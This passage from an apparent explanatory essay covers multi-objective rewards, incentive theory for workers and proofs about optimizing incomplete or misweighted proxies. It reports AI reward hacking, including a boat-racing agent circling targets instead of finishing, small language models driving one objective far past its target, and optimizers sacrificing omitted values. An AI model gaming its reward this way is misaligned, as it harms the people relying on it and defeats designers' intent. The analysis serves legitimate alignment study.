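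Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. They also multiplied one reward at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100. The table gives average scores during learning.

| Rule | Breakable bottles | Unbreakable bottles | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.5 | 28.8 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Safety threshold | 1.8 | 27.1 | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| SFELLA | 6.5 | 28.0 | 4.4 | −10.3 |
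| SFELLA, safety reward × 10 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Plain sum, safety reward × 100 | 6.1 | 27.4 | 4.0 | 10.9 |

At the original scale, SFELLA beat the threshold in three worlds and lost badly in Sokoban. After learning ended, the best of the new rules and the threshold scored about the same, so SFELLA's advantage was mainly that it made fewer mistakes while learning, which still matters for an agent that has to learn in the real world.

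The last row weakens the case for curvature. A plain sum with a hundred times the weight on safety beat the threshold in all four worlds. It came within 0.6 points of SFELLA in three and beat it by 21 points in Sokoban. This comparison favors the sum, because its weight was picked after the results were known. But SFELLA needed rescaling too, and multiplying its safety reward by 100 instead of 10 lowered its score with breakable bottles to −3.5. In these worlds, getting the relative scale right mattered more than curving the score.

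The grid worlds are also an undemanding test of curvature. Each has a few routes to a fixed goal, and no discovery makes one objective a hundred times easier to achieve than the other. A weight that works for these routes can therefore keep working, but the examples in which an objective becomes easier to achieve give no reason to expect this elsewhere.

Smith and colleagues also tried transforming each reward as it arrived, instead of the agent's estimates of total future reward. SFELLA then lost its advantage with breakable bottles and did much worse than the threshold in Doors. In another experiment, they rounded the estimates before transforming them, to imitate a threshold's insensitivity to small changes. Rounding the safety estimate to the nearest whole number lowered SFELLA's score with breakable bottles from about 6.6 to 4.1, and rounding to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.4. The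 rounding results support their explanation that a smooth score helps an agent learn because every small improvement counts.

In a later experiment, the same researchers made one objective easier. Their agent had to balance food, drink and gold, and they raised the gold available per visit from 0.1 to 1.6. An agent with a bounded exponential transform visited the gold most often when a visit yielded between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often above that. The SFELLA agent's visits rose and then leveled off, with almost no change between 0.8 and 1.6. At 1.6, it spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 40 for the agent with the bounded transform. Both patterns fit the calculation above, in which an agent with a bounded function shifts effort away from whatever becomes easy, while one with a logarithm keeps the same share of its effort there.

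### Language models with two targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep several objectives in balance when a prompt describes them. It ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model on each task. At every step, the model received its past actions and a separate reward for each objective, but no combined score.

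In one task, two models were each tested on keeping two independent, randomly drifting quantities near a target of 100. A model could add to either quantity but not subtract, and it earned one point per unit added. If a quantity was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance from the target. Both models mostly succeeded when there was only one quantity to manage, but with two, each model sometimes drove one quantity far past its target.

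In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within ten units of the target for about 40 steps. It then added to the second quantity at almost every step and finished 227 units too high. In another run, it added steadily larger amounts, up to 325 at a time, and finished almost 11,000 units too high.

In another task, the model divided ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. Rewards were logarithmic, with a penalty that grew with the imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from the eleventh step it gave everything to the first total. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Before the penalty, the rewards for that run add up to about 254, compared with 337 for an even division.

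Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs and don't report how often each failure occurred. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a related post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averages over runs hide the pattern because failures start at different steps and a run that favors the first objective cancels out one that favors the second. A count of failed runs would avoid both problems. They also report that telling the models to balance the objectives improved results considerably, though some runs still failed.

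One of their hypotheses is that language models tend to maximize one objective and neglect the rest because developers train them on linear sums of rewards. They suggest training with concave scores instead. But in these runs, the models did badly even by the sum of the rewards they saw. In the step where GPT-4o mini added 325 units, it earned 325 points and lost about 110,000. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's last step, it earned about 1 point and lost 460 to the imbalance penalty. Giving the ten units to the other total would have earned about 6 points and reduced the penalty.

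An optimizer of the plain sum would have avoided both mistakes. Another of the paper's hypotheses is that a model starts to copy the pattern of its own recent actions. This fits these runs better, especially the one in which each addition was usually five units larger than the last. If that is the cause, a lower elasticity in the displayed rewards wouldn't help, because the model is no longer responding to them.

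## Paying an agent for several tasks

A worker who earns a bonus for one part of a job may neglect the other parts. Economists call this a *multitask principal-agent problem*, in which the employer is the principal and the worker is the agent. It resembles training a program on several rewards, except that a worker also finds some work tiring. Substitutability therefore matters both in what the employer values and in how burdensome the work is. For the employer, one task may or may not make up for another, as with the components in earlier sections. For the worker, tasks are *substitutes in the agent's costs* if doing more of one makes further effort on the other more burdensome, for example because both have to fit into the same working day. They are complements in the agent's costs if doing one makes the other easier.

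### Effort, noise and the pay rate

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills and creative thinking, when standardized tests measure only basic skills. The teacher puts effort *t1* into basic skills and *t2* into creative thinking, at a personal cost *C(t1, t2)*. The school receives a benefit *B(t1, t2)*. It can't observe effort directly, so it pays a fixed wage plus a rate *a* for each point of measured performance, which is *t1* plus a random error.

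The error makes the teacher's pay uncertain, and a risk-averse teacher wants compensation for that. In the model, this compensation is ½·r·v·a², where r measures risk aversion and v is the variance of the error. The best rate maximizes what the school and the teacher gain together:

B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·v·a²

The fixed wage drops out because it only divides this total between them.

The teacher adds effort to basic skills until the next unit costs as much as it pays, and to creative thinking until the next unit is no longer enjoyable. If the tasks are substitutes in the teacher's costs, raising t1 makes the last unit of t2 unpleasant, so the teacher cuts back on creative thinking. The best rate takes this into account:

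a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·v·(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the school's gains from one more unit of each kind of effort. C11 and C22 measure how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C12 measures how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of the other. The ratio C12/C22 is the amount of creative teaching lost for each unit of effort added to basic skills. The table sets B1, B2, C11 and C22 to 1.

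| C12 | Best rate without measurement error | Best rate when r·v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 (close substitutes) | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Measuring one task poorly also weakens the best incentive for the other. Suppose C12 is 0.5, r is 1, and the school measures basic skills perfectly. If it also measures creative thinking perfectly, the best rate for basic skills is 1. That rate falls to 0.75 if the measure of creative thinking has an error variance of 1, and to 0.5 if creative thinking can't be measured at all.

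Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the formula includes interactions between the tasks in the teacher's costs but not in the school's benefit. The school's elasticity still matters, because it determines how B2 changes relative to B1 as creative teaching becomes scarce. B2/B1 is the school's marginal rate of substitution, and the best rate of pay for test scores is positive only while B2/B1 is below C22/C12. If C12 is 0.5 and C22 is 1, that threshold is 2, so a school that values another unit of creative teaching more than twice as much as another unit of basic skills should not reward test scores.

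### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who cares about total effort but not how it is divided between tasks, and who is willing to do some work without a bonus. They prove that if the employer gets no benefit without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

Suppose working T hours a week costs a teacher (T − 30)² dollars, so on a fixed wage the teacher is happy to work 30 hours. The school values a week at $40 times a CES score of the hours spent on test preparation and on reasoning, with equal weights. The teacher doesn't care how to divide the 30 hours and agrees to spend 15 on each task. The score is then 15 at every σ, so the week is worth $600 to the school.

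Even a bonus of one cent per hour of test preparation makes the teacher spend every working hour on it. A larger bonus also makes the teacher work longer. The next table gives the joint gain under the best positive bonus.

| The school's σ | Fixed wage | Best bonus for test preparation |
|---|---|---|
| infinite (sum) | $600 | $700 |
| 10 | $600 | $641 |
| 4 | $600 | $539 |
| 2 | $600 | $325 |
| 1 or less | $600 | close to $0 |

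Under the sum, a bonus of $20 an hour raises the teacher's hours to 40, which are worth $800 and cost the teacher $100. At σ = 2, the best bonus is $10, and the teacher spends 35 hours on test preparation, worth $350, at a cost of $25. The fixed wage is better whenever σ is below about 6, so the bonus can do harm even when reasoning isn't essential.

The shift is abrupt because the teacher maximizes a weighted sum on a straight frontier, with zero weight on reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same logic to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely penalize delay, although commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, so they have less reason to fear that a builder will rush.

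An employer can change the job instead of the pay. It can forbid activities that compete with the work, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend most when performance is hard to measure. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the other tasks to another worker with weaker incentives. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and a factory can't easily make one person responsible for the quantity of its goods and another for the quality of the same goods.

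### Paying only for success at both

An employer who can measure both tasks can also make the reward for one depend on success at the other. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study tasks that are complements for the employer, who wants both done, but substitutes for the agent, who would rather concentrate on one. They show that the best pay scheme must make the agent treat the tasks as complements too, by giving large rewards only for success at more than one task.

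Suppose a salesperson has ten hours to win a new customer and keep an old one. Each hour spent on the new customer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and each hour spent on the old one adds 5. The employer profits only if both efforts succeed. If it pays $100 for each success, the salesperson earns an expected $10 per hour on the new customer and $5 per hour on the old one. The salesperson therefore spends all ten hours on the new customer, and the chance of succeeding at both is zero.

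Doubling the reward for the old customer would only make every division of the hours yield the same expected pay, as on any straight frontier, and a small misjudgment of the difficulty would make the salesperson specialize fully again. If the employer instead pays $800 for succeeding with both customers and nothing otherwise, expected pay is proportional to the product of the hours spent on each. The salesperson therefore spends five hours on each and has a 12.5% chance of succeeding with both, so expected pay is still $100.

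MacDonald and Marx find that the best scheme is typically *nonmonotone*, so a better result sometimes brings lower pay. In the example, a salesperson who works only on the new customer always has exactly one success, while one who divides their time equally fails at both tasks in 37.5% of cases. An employer who wants to protect the salesperson from the risk of failure without rewarding specialization might therefore pay more for two failures than for one success. But someone who did no work would also fail twice, which limits how large that payment can be.

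The conditional reward that Liu and colleagues used for language models applies part of the same idea, since it gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. A reward given only for joint success would be harder to learn from, as strict vetoes are. It would also require a measure of both tasks, which the school in the earlier example doesn't have.

Agents can also concentrate their effort too much when tasks aren't substitutes. *Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) models an agent, such as a manager who oversees several projects, whose tasks can be complements or substitutes. It identifies excessive concentration of effort as a separate source of inefficiency, which also leads to too little risk taking.

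### Bonuses in Chinese factories

To test the theory, researchers need to observe the quality that the employer doesn't. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, which studied 126 workers at five makers of clocks and electronics in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packaging. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and recorded each worker's defects.

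After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

The bonus raised hourly output by about 16% over encouragement alone. The average defect rate, measured as a share of all the defects a worker could have made, was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with encouragement and 1.6% with the bonus. After accounting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus increased the defect rate by 72% over encouragement. This estimate uses logarithms, and workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers replaced those zeros with a tiny positive number. They found that the size of that number didn't affect the result, but the simple averages show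 an increase of only about a third.

Defects remained rare by either measure, and output rose even after subtracting them. A firm would gain from such a bonus if higher quantity can make up for lower quality, but an alarm maker might not if a faulty alarm costs it far more than one it never made.

The effects depended strongly on how the factory normally paid its workers. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among those who already earned a piece rate, it raised output by about 4% and did not significantly change defects. Piece-rate workers already had a reason to favor quantity, so the bonus added little to their incentive.

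### Evidence against a trade-off

Most earlier studies found weaker effects or none. Hong and colleagues cite several field experiments in which paying for quantity didn't affect quality, and one in which workers on piece rates produced better work than those on a flat wage. They suspect that employers in these studies could usually see quality even when they didn't pay for it. Installers of car windshields, for example, had to replace faulty ones at their own cost. When a journal paid referees to meet a deadline, their recommendations to the editor were just as good, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

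In another test, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, evaluated a charity's two-year program in 50 Kenyan schools, chosen at random from 100. Teachers won prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school did well, or improved a lot, on district exams. The prize formula gave very low scores to pupils who missed the exam, to discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away. The table shows the effects in the second year, with test results in standard deviations.

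| Outcome | Difference from comparison schools |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 |
| Share of pupils taking the district exam | +7 percentage points |
| District exam scores | +0.14 |
| Scores on a separate exam without prizes | −0.02 |

About two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from more pupils taking the exam. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they assigned no more homework than teachers in comparison schools and were absent just as often. The dropout rate didn't change, and the gain disappeared once the program ended.

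These teachers responded narrowly, and broader learning did not improve, but there is no clear sign that they neglected anything else. This is possibly because preparation sessions usually take place in evenings, weekends and vacations, so teachers didn't have to take the time from ordinary lessons. In the model, this would mean that C12 is close to zero. The evidence is imprecise, though, and doesn't rule out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations on the separate exam. Hong and colleagues report that a teacher-pay experiment in India also found no harm to unrewarded outcomes.

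### From workers to reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with employment contracts. A contract is *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. The paper argues that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so designers should expect errors and choose rewards that work well despite them.

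Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward speed, safety and legal driving, but not the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. A strong reward for speed may then make the car drive less cooperatively. They suggest weakening the reward for speed, or in some cases leaving an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

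This advice needs some adjustment for programs, which have no effort costs of their own. If a program is rewarded only for speed, halving the reward doesn't change which policy is best. In the teacher example, a smaller bonus leads to fewer hours only because long hours are tiring. Without that cost, any positive bonus would make the teacher work every available hour. Weakening a reward therefore changes the program's best policy only if something else, such as another reward, favors a different policy.

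For language models, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can serve this purpose. The original model's behavior corresponds to the 30 hours the teacher works for a fixed wage. If the original model already does the unmeasured task reasonably well, training it only lightly on the measured task may be the best choice. But a fixed wage is useless for a program that starts from random behavior, because such a program learns nothing from a constant reward.

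Most programs also lack risk aversion, since they maximize average reward. Random measurement error is then no longer a reason to weaken incentives, as it is in the formula. The fixed-wage result still holds because it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that weak incentives can be justified, as they are with random error, when an agent can manipulate the measure and doing so wastes resources. This reason probably matters more for programs than for most workers.

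Differences in difficulty can be much larger for a program than for an employee. An employer who pays separately for two measured tasks has to make an hour of each about equally rewarding. A garage owner knows roughly how long a repair takes, but a designer may not know that a program can earn one reward a thousand times faster than another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a program for points. The program scored highly by circling around the same targets and never finished the race.

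Human workers also follow rules that their contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone paid per box to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that reliable alignment will require systems that can consult the norms surrounding a task, as the worker does.

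These unwritten rules may explain why quality in the Chinese factories fell so little. The workers had almost no financial reason to avoid defects, yet their average defect rate stayed below 2%. Experiments on people may therefore understate how far an optimizer would sacrifice an unmeasured task. Language models learn a lot about human norms from text, but this didn't keep the summaries in Lu and Jiang's experiments from collapsing.

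## Components left out or wrongly weighted

If a city leaves parks out of its score, a strong optimizer sacrifices them whether the score adds the values for roads and clinics, multiplies them or takes the lower of the two. The choice of aggregator affects only how the optimizer divides resources among the components in the score. A component outside the score gets whatever the optimizer can't use elsewhere. Similarly, a bonus for test results pulls a teacher away from creative work.

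*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves this in a general model. The true value depends on several components, called attributes in the paper, and the proxy depends on only some of them. Each component has a lowest possible level. A single constraint limits which combinations of levels are feasible, and raising any component leaves less room to raise the others. The proxy can be any continuous function that increases with each of its own components. By Theorem 1, if the optimizer settles on a final state, every component the proxy omits is at its lowest level in that state.

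If an omitted component were still above its lowest level, the optimizer could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then spend those resources on a component in the proxy and raise the score. The optimizer would therefore not settle until every omitted component was at its lowest level.

The minimum rule doesn't quite fit the theorem, because raising a single component may leave the minimum unchanged. But the optimizer can still raise the minimum by spreading the freed resources over all the components in the proxy. This fails once a component reaches a ceiling that stops the score from rising. Taking resources from the parks then has no effect on the score, so the optimizer is indifferent to whether the parks keep them.

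The theorem also covers proxies that merely correlate with what the designer wants. As Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the proof does not use the true value. Suppose a designer cares only about component 1 but scores component 2, because the two usually go together. If the two components compete for resources, a strong enough optimizer drives component 1 to its lowest level.

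This competition is the assumption most open to doubt. The Kenyan teachers' extra exam sessions, for example, may not have taken any time from ordinary lessons. An omitted component can also be useful to the optimizer. If unhappy users leave a website, an optimizer that maximizes advertising revenue will keep them just content enough to stay.

### A website with four components

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers use the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four levels at 100.

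With zero as the lowest level, the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Optimizing the proxy leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and so would optimizing the product or the minimum of revenue and engagement. If the true value is the sum of all four components, it falls from 20 in the best state to 14.1 in this one. If it is their product or their minimum, it falls to zero.

The next table shows how much of the best possible value remains when the proxy contains one, two, three or all four components.

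| Components in the proxy | Final state | True value is the sum | True value has σ = 2 | True value is the product or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 2 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 71% | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 87% | 65% | 0% |
| 4 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each component that the designers add to the proxy improves the result when the true value is the sum of the components. But if the true value is the product of four components, adding a second and a third to the proxy achieves nothing unless the designers also add the fourth.

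The proxy may work well for a while before the optimizer reaches these final states. Suppose the website starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being because it shows the newest posts first. The optimizer first uses up the spare capacity, then lowers diversity and well-being together.

| State | Proxy | Sum of all four | Geometric mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 | 4.2 |
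| (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 | 4.7 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) | 12.8 | 18.8 | 4.4 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 2.6 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

The sum and the geometric mean peak at the same point and fall below their starting values at similar points. The sum does so when diversity and well-being drop to 2.3, and the geometric mean does so when they drop to 2.8. The elasticity of the true value therefore has little effect on when the optimizer starts to do harm, but a large effect on how much harm the last steps do. In the last step, the proxy rises by 1%, the sum falls by 12%, and the geometric mean falls to zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the general pattern when a proxy omits something important, with large losses in the omitted features for tiny gains in the proxy.

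### How far an omitted component can fall

Theorem 1 shows that the final state is lopsided, but a lopsided state isn't always bad. Suppose the true value is x1 + 2·x2, the two levels can add up to at most 5, and the proxy is x2. The optimizer gives up component 1 and goes to (0, 5), which is also the best state by the true value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which every incomplete proxy does harm. They first set aside the lower limits on the components and, for any given value, consider all states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least that much. This set must be *compact*, which roughly means that if we keep changing the world in any one direction, we eventually violate the constraint or drop below the given value. They prove in Theorem 2 that this condition holds for every value if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy can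 push the true value below any level we name, provided that an omitted component can fall far enough. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns and rising costs.

Neth considers this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because omitted components may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. In Neth's example, the true value is x1 + x2, the proxy is x1, and the constraint is 2^x1 + 2^x2 ≤ 20, with neither level below zero. The condition holds, and the best state is (3.32, 3.32), with a true value of 6.64. An optimizer of the proxy ends at (4.25, 0). This raises the true value from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2), but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3). If component 2 could fall to −1, the optimizer would end at (4.29, −1), where the true value is lower than at either start.

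The condition is too strong because it excludes every true value that has a lower bound. If nothing can be worth less than zero, every state that satisfies the constraint is worth at least zero, and without lowest levels the set of these states is unbounded. The condition therefore excludes products. It also excludes the sum in Neth's example once an S-shaped curve maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The curve doesn't change which states are better than which, so the optimizer does the same damage.

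The second objection is fairly easy to answer. The proof of harm treats each value separately, so it still works if we require compactness only for values above the worst possible one. The first objection stands, because whether the optimizer does harm depends on how low the omitted components can go.

### Balance and essential components

Neth proposes two conditions that take the lowest levels as given:

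- *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest possible true value keeps at least one omitted component above its lowest level. An optimizer of the proxy then can't end in a best state, because it drives all omitted components to their lowest levels.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted component is above its lowest level at the start, and every feasible state with that component at its lowest level is worse than the start. An optimizer of the proxy then ends up doing worse than if it had done nothing.

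In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state is (3.32, 3.32). Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because the best state without component 2 has a value of 4.25. Neth also calculates that maximizing the proxy loses 2.4 compared with the best state, which is the most a designer should give up to find out the true value and maximize that instead. Compared with the start, maximizing the proxy loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

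Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the components to people bargaining over fixed resources. An incomplete proxy is like a deal made while some of those people are absent. The best deal for everyone is unlikely to leave all the absent people with nothing.

Actual Balance is more demanding, and whether it holds depends heavily on the elasticity σ of the true value. If an omitted component is essential and can fall to zero, every state without it is worth zero, while any start with all components above zero has positive value. Actual Balance therefore holds for every such start, however poor. When σ is above 1, it holds only if the start is good enough. The table uses Neth's constraint, with equal weights and both components starting at the same level.

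| σ of the true value | Optimizing the proxy does harm if both components start above |
|---|---|
| infinite (sum) | 2.12 |
| 4 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 or less | 0 |

It matters that the essential component can fall to zero. If a law the optimizer can't break keeps component 2 at 1 or above, the optimizer ends at (4.17, 1). Under the product rule, that state is worth 4.17, slightly more than the value of 4 at a start of (2, 2). An outside limit can therefore protect a component the score omits, which no choice of aggregator can do. This example doesn't show whether the things people value are essential in this sense.

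Neth acknowledges that these results describe only the long run. They don't show how soon the true value starts to fall, which depends on the path the optimizer takes.

### The right components with the wrong weights

A designer who lists every component can still weight them badly. Suppose the true value weights the website's four components equally, but the proxy gives revenue and engagement nine times the weight of diversity and well-being.

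| Proxy | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Sum of all four | Geometric mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity and well-being omitted | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 7.0 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 2.3 |
| Product rule | 6.7 | 2.2 | 17.9 | 3.9 |
| Harmonic mean (σ = 0.5) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 18.9 | 4.4 |
| Minimum rule | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

Giving a component far too little weight is better than omitting it, and much better if the proxy has a low elasticity. The minimum rule does best because it ignores the weights, but this result overstates its merit. The rule reaches the best state only because all four components happen to be equally valuable and equally hard to raise.

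A small error in the weights can do much more damage when a component is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a program that receives a large reward M for reaching a terminal goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for every step at an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching the terminal goal, the program earns the most by staying at the instrumental goal forever. For example, if it takes 1,000 steps to reach the terminal goal again, doing so earns an average of only about M/1,000 per step, compared with M/20 per step for staying at the instrumental goal.

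In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study how much harm wrong weights can do in general. They define a *tradeoff proxy* as a continuous score that rises with every component people care about but may trade the components off at different rates than the true value does. An optimizer of such a proxy ends on the Pareto frontier, because anywhere else it could raise one component without lowering any other.

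Their Theorem 6.1 shows that including every component gives no further protection. If the feasible set is bounded, some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring the true value down to a given level or below if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value that low. The worst point on the frontier therefore maximizes some proxy that includes every component.

In one example, a program buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its designers have trained it to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every point on the curved frontier is best for some tradeoff proxy, including the point with the most meals and no satisfaction.

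If the frontier is rounded, a proxy that selects this extreme point must have an odd shape. On the circular frontier x1² + x2² = 100², no sum with positive weights selects (100, 0). The score x1 + x2²/400 does, because the first units of component 2 add almost nothing to it. Using a product excludes scores like this, but the optimizer can still end up close to the same point if the weights are bad enough. It chooses about (99.5, 10) when component 2 has a weight of 0.01 in the product, and about (100, 1) when the weight is 0.0001.

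The worst point on the frontier usually isn't the worst feasible state, because the restaurant could also serve few meals and have nobody like them. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, such as a rhombus with a corner that is neither better on both components nor worse on both than any other state.

This reassurance fails if a component is essential. If the restaurant's true value is the product of meals and satisfaction, then serving 100 meals with no satisfaction is worth as little as serving none. The theorem assumes that the true value always rises with each component, but a product doesn't rise when another component is zero. The part of the proof that constructs the harmful proxy still applies to products, because it requires only that the true value be continuous.

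Checking the proxy against human judgment may not reveal the problem. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which give four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the collision a value of 1 matches human judgment on 75% of the settings, yet an optimizer that follows it causes the collision. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so a single fatal error becomes harder to find.

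Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. It would be natural to give simpler functions higher probability, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

Simple cases suggest that the loss from wrong weights varies a great deal. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum with random weights, so that the optimizer is equally likely to end anywhere on a circular frontier. On average, the designer gets 90% of the best possible value if the true value is the plain sum, and 76% if it is the geometric mean. On the straight frontier x1 + x2 = 100, any unequal weights send the optimizer to a corner, where one component is zero. The designer loses nothing if the true value is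 the plain sum, which is 100 everywhere on this frontier, but gets zero value if it is the geometric mean.

### Keeping omitted components fixed

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the optimizer from changing any omitted component. The proxy is then the true value with the omitted components held at their starting levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. From (3, 3, 6, 6), the website's optimizer can use only the spare capacity, and it stops at (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6). The sum rises from 18 to 19.5, about three-quarters of the possible gain. If the website had no spare capacity, the optimizer could at most shift resources between revenue and engagement.

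Making the optimizer leave omitted components alone is difficult because there are many of them and nobody has listed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that early methods instead limit how much the optimizer changes the overall state of the world, and they expect a robust version to remain hard to build. A strict version would also rule out any action that changed even one omitted component, so the optimizer would often have to do nothing, as it would under the minimum rule applied to changes from the status quo.

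### Changing the proxy along the way

Designers can also replace the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell choose its components by their *sensitivity*, the gain in true value per unit of the limiting resource. In symbols, it is

sensitivity of component i = (∂U/∂xi) / (∂C/∂xi)

where U is the true value and C measures how much of the resource a state uses. For the website, with the sum as its true value, this is 1/(2·xi). At (3, 3, 6, 6), revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.17, while diversity and well-being have 0.08. The designers' proxy therefore starts with the right two components. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. Beyond that point diversity and well-being are the more sensitive pair, and the designers should have changed the proxy or stopped.

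Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive components, raising the proxy also raises the true value as long as the optimizer stays close to the current state. Designers can repeat these small improvements by updating the proxy often enough. If each proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive components, and the optimizer keeps all others fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state.

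The guarantee for omitted components that can change assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing, lowering an omitted component only to free resources for the proxy. Otherwise it might destroy most of the website's diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the designers' only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The guarantee also requires the optimizer to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and to let them change its proxy.

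Neth objects that designers use proxies because they can't measure everything. To calculate sensitivities, they would have to measure every component and the true value, and then they would hardly need a proxy. This objection is decisive for components that nobody can measure, but less so for those that are only expensive to measure. A website can't survey its users' well-being after every recommendation, but it can do so twice a year. How often it needs to survey them depends on the optimizer's speed, so a stronger optimizer requires more frequent surveys.

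The surveys would be more informative if the true value had a low elasticity of substitution. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the true value is 7 times as sensitive to diversity and well-being as to revenue and engagement if it is the sum of the four, and 49 times as sensitive if it is their product.

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy: stop whenever the true value starts to fall, then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. But the effects of optimizing the proxy may be delayed, and a natural disaster or a hostile competitor could cause an unrelated decline. The decline may also be small at first. When the website's proxy climbs from 10 to 12.8, the sum falls by only 6%, which a noisy survey could easily miss.

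### Limiting the optimizer

If the designers can neither complete the proxy nor keep correcting it, they can still limit how strongly the optimizer pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a capable enough optimizer does worse than an untrained program on almost any fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. This can happen because a highly capable robot with the wrong proxy can make large changes to the world, while an untrained one just falls over. Under these conditions, a safe proxy would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what its designers want.

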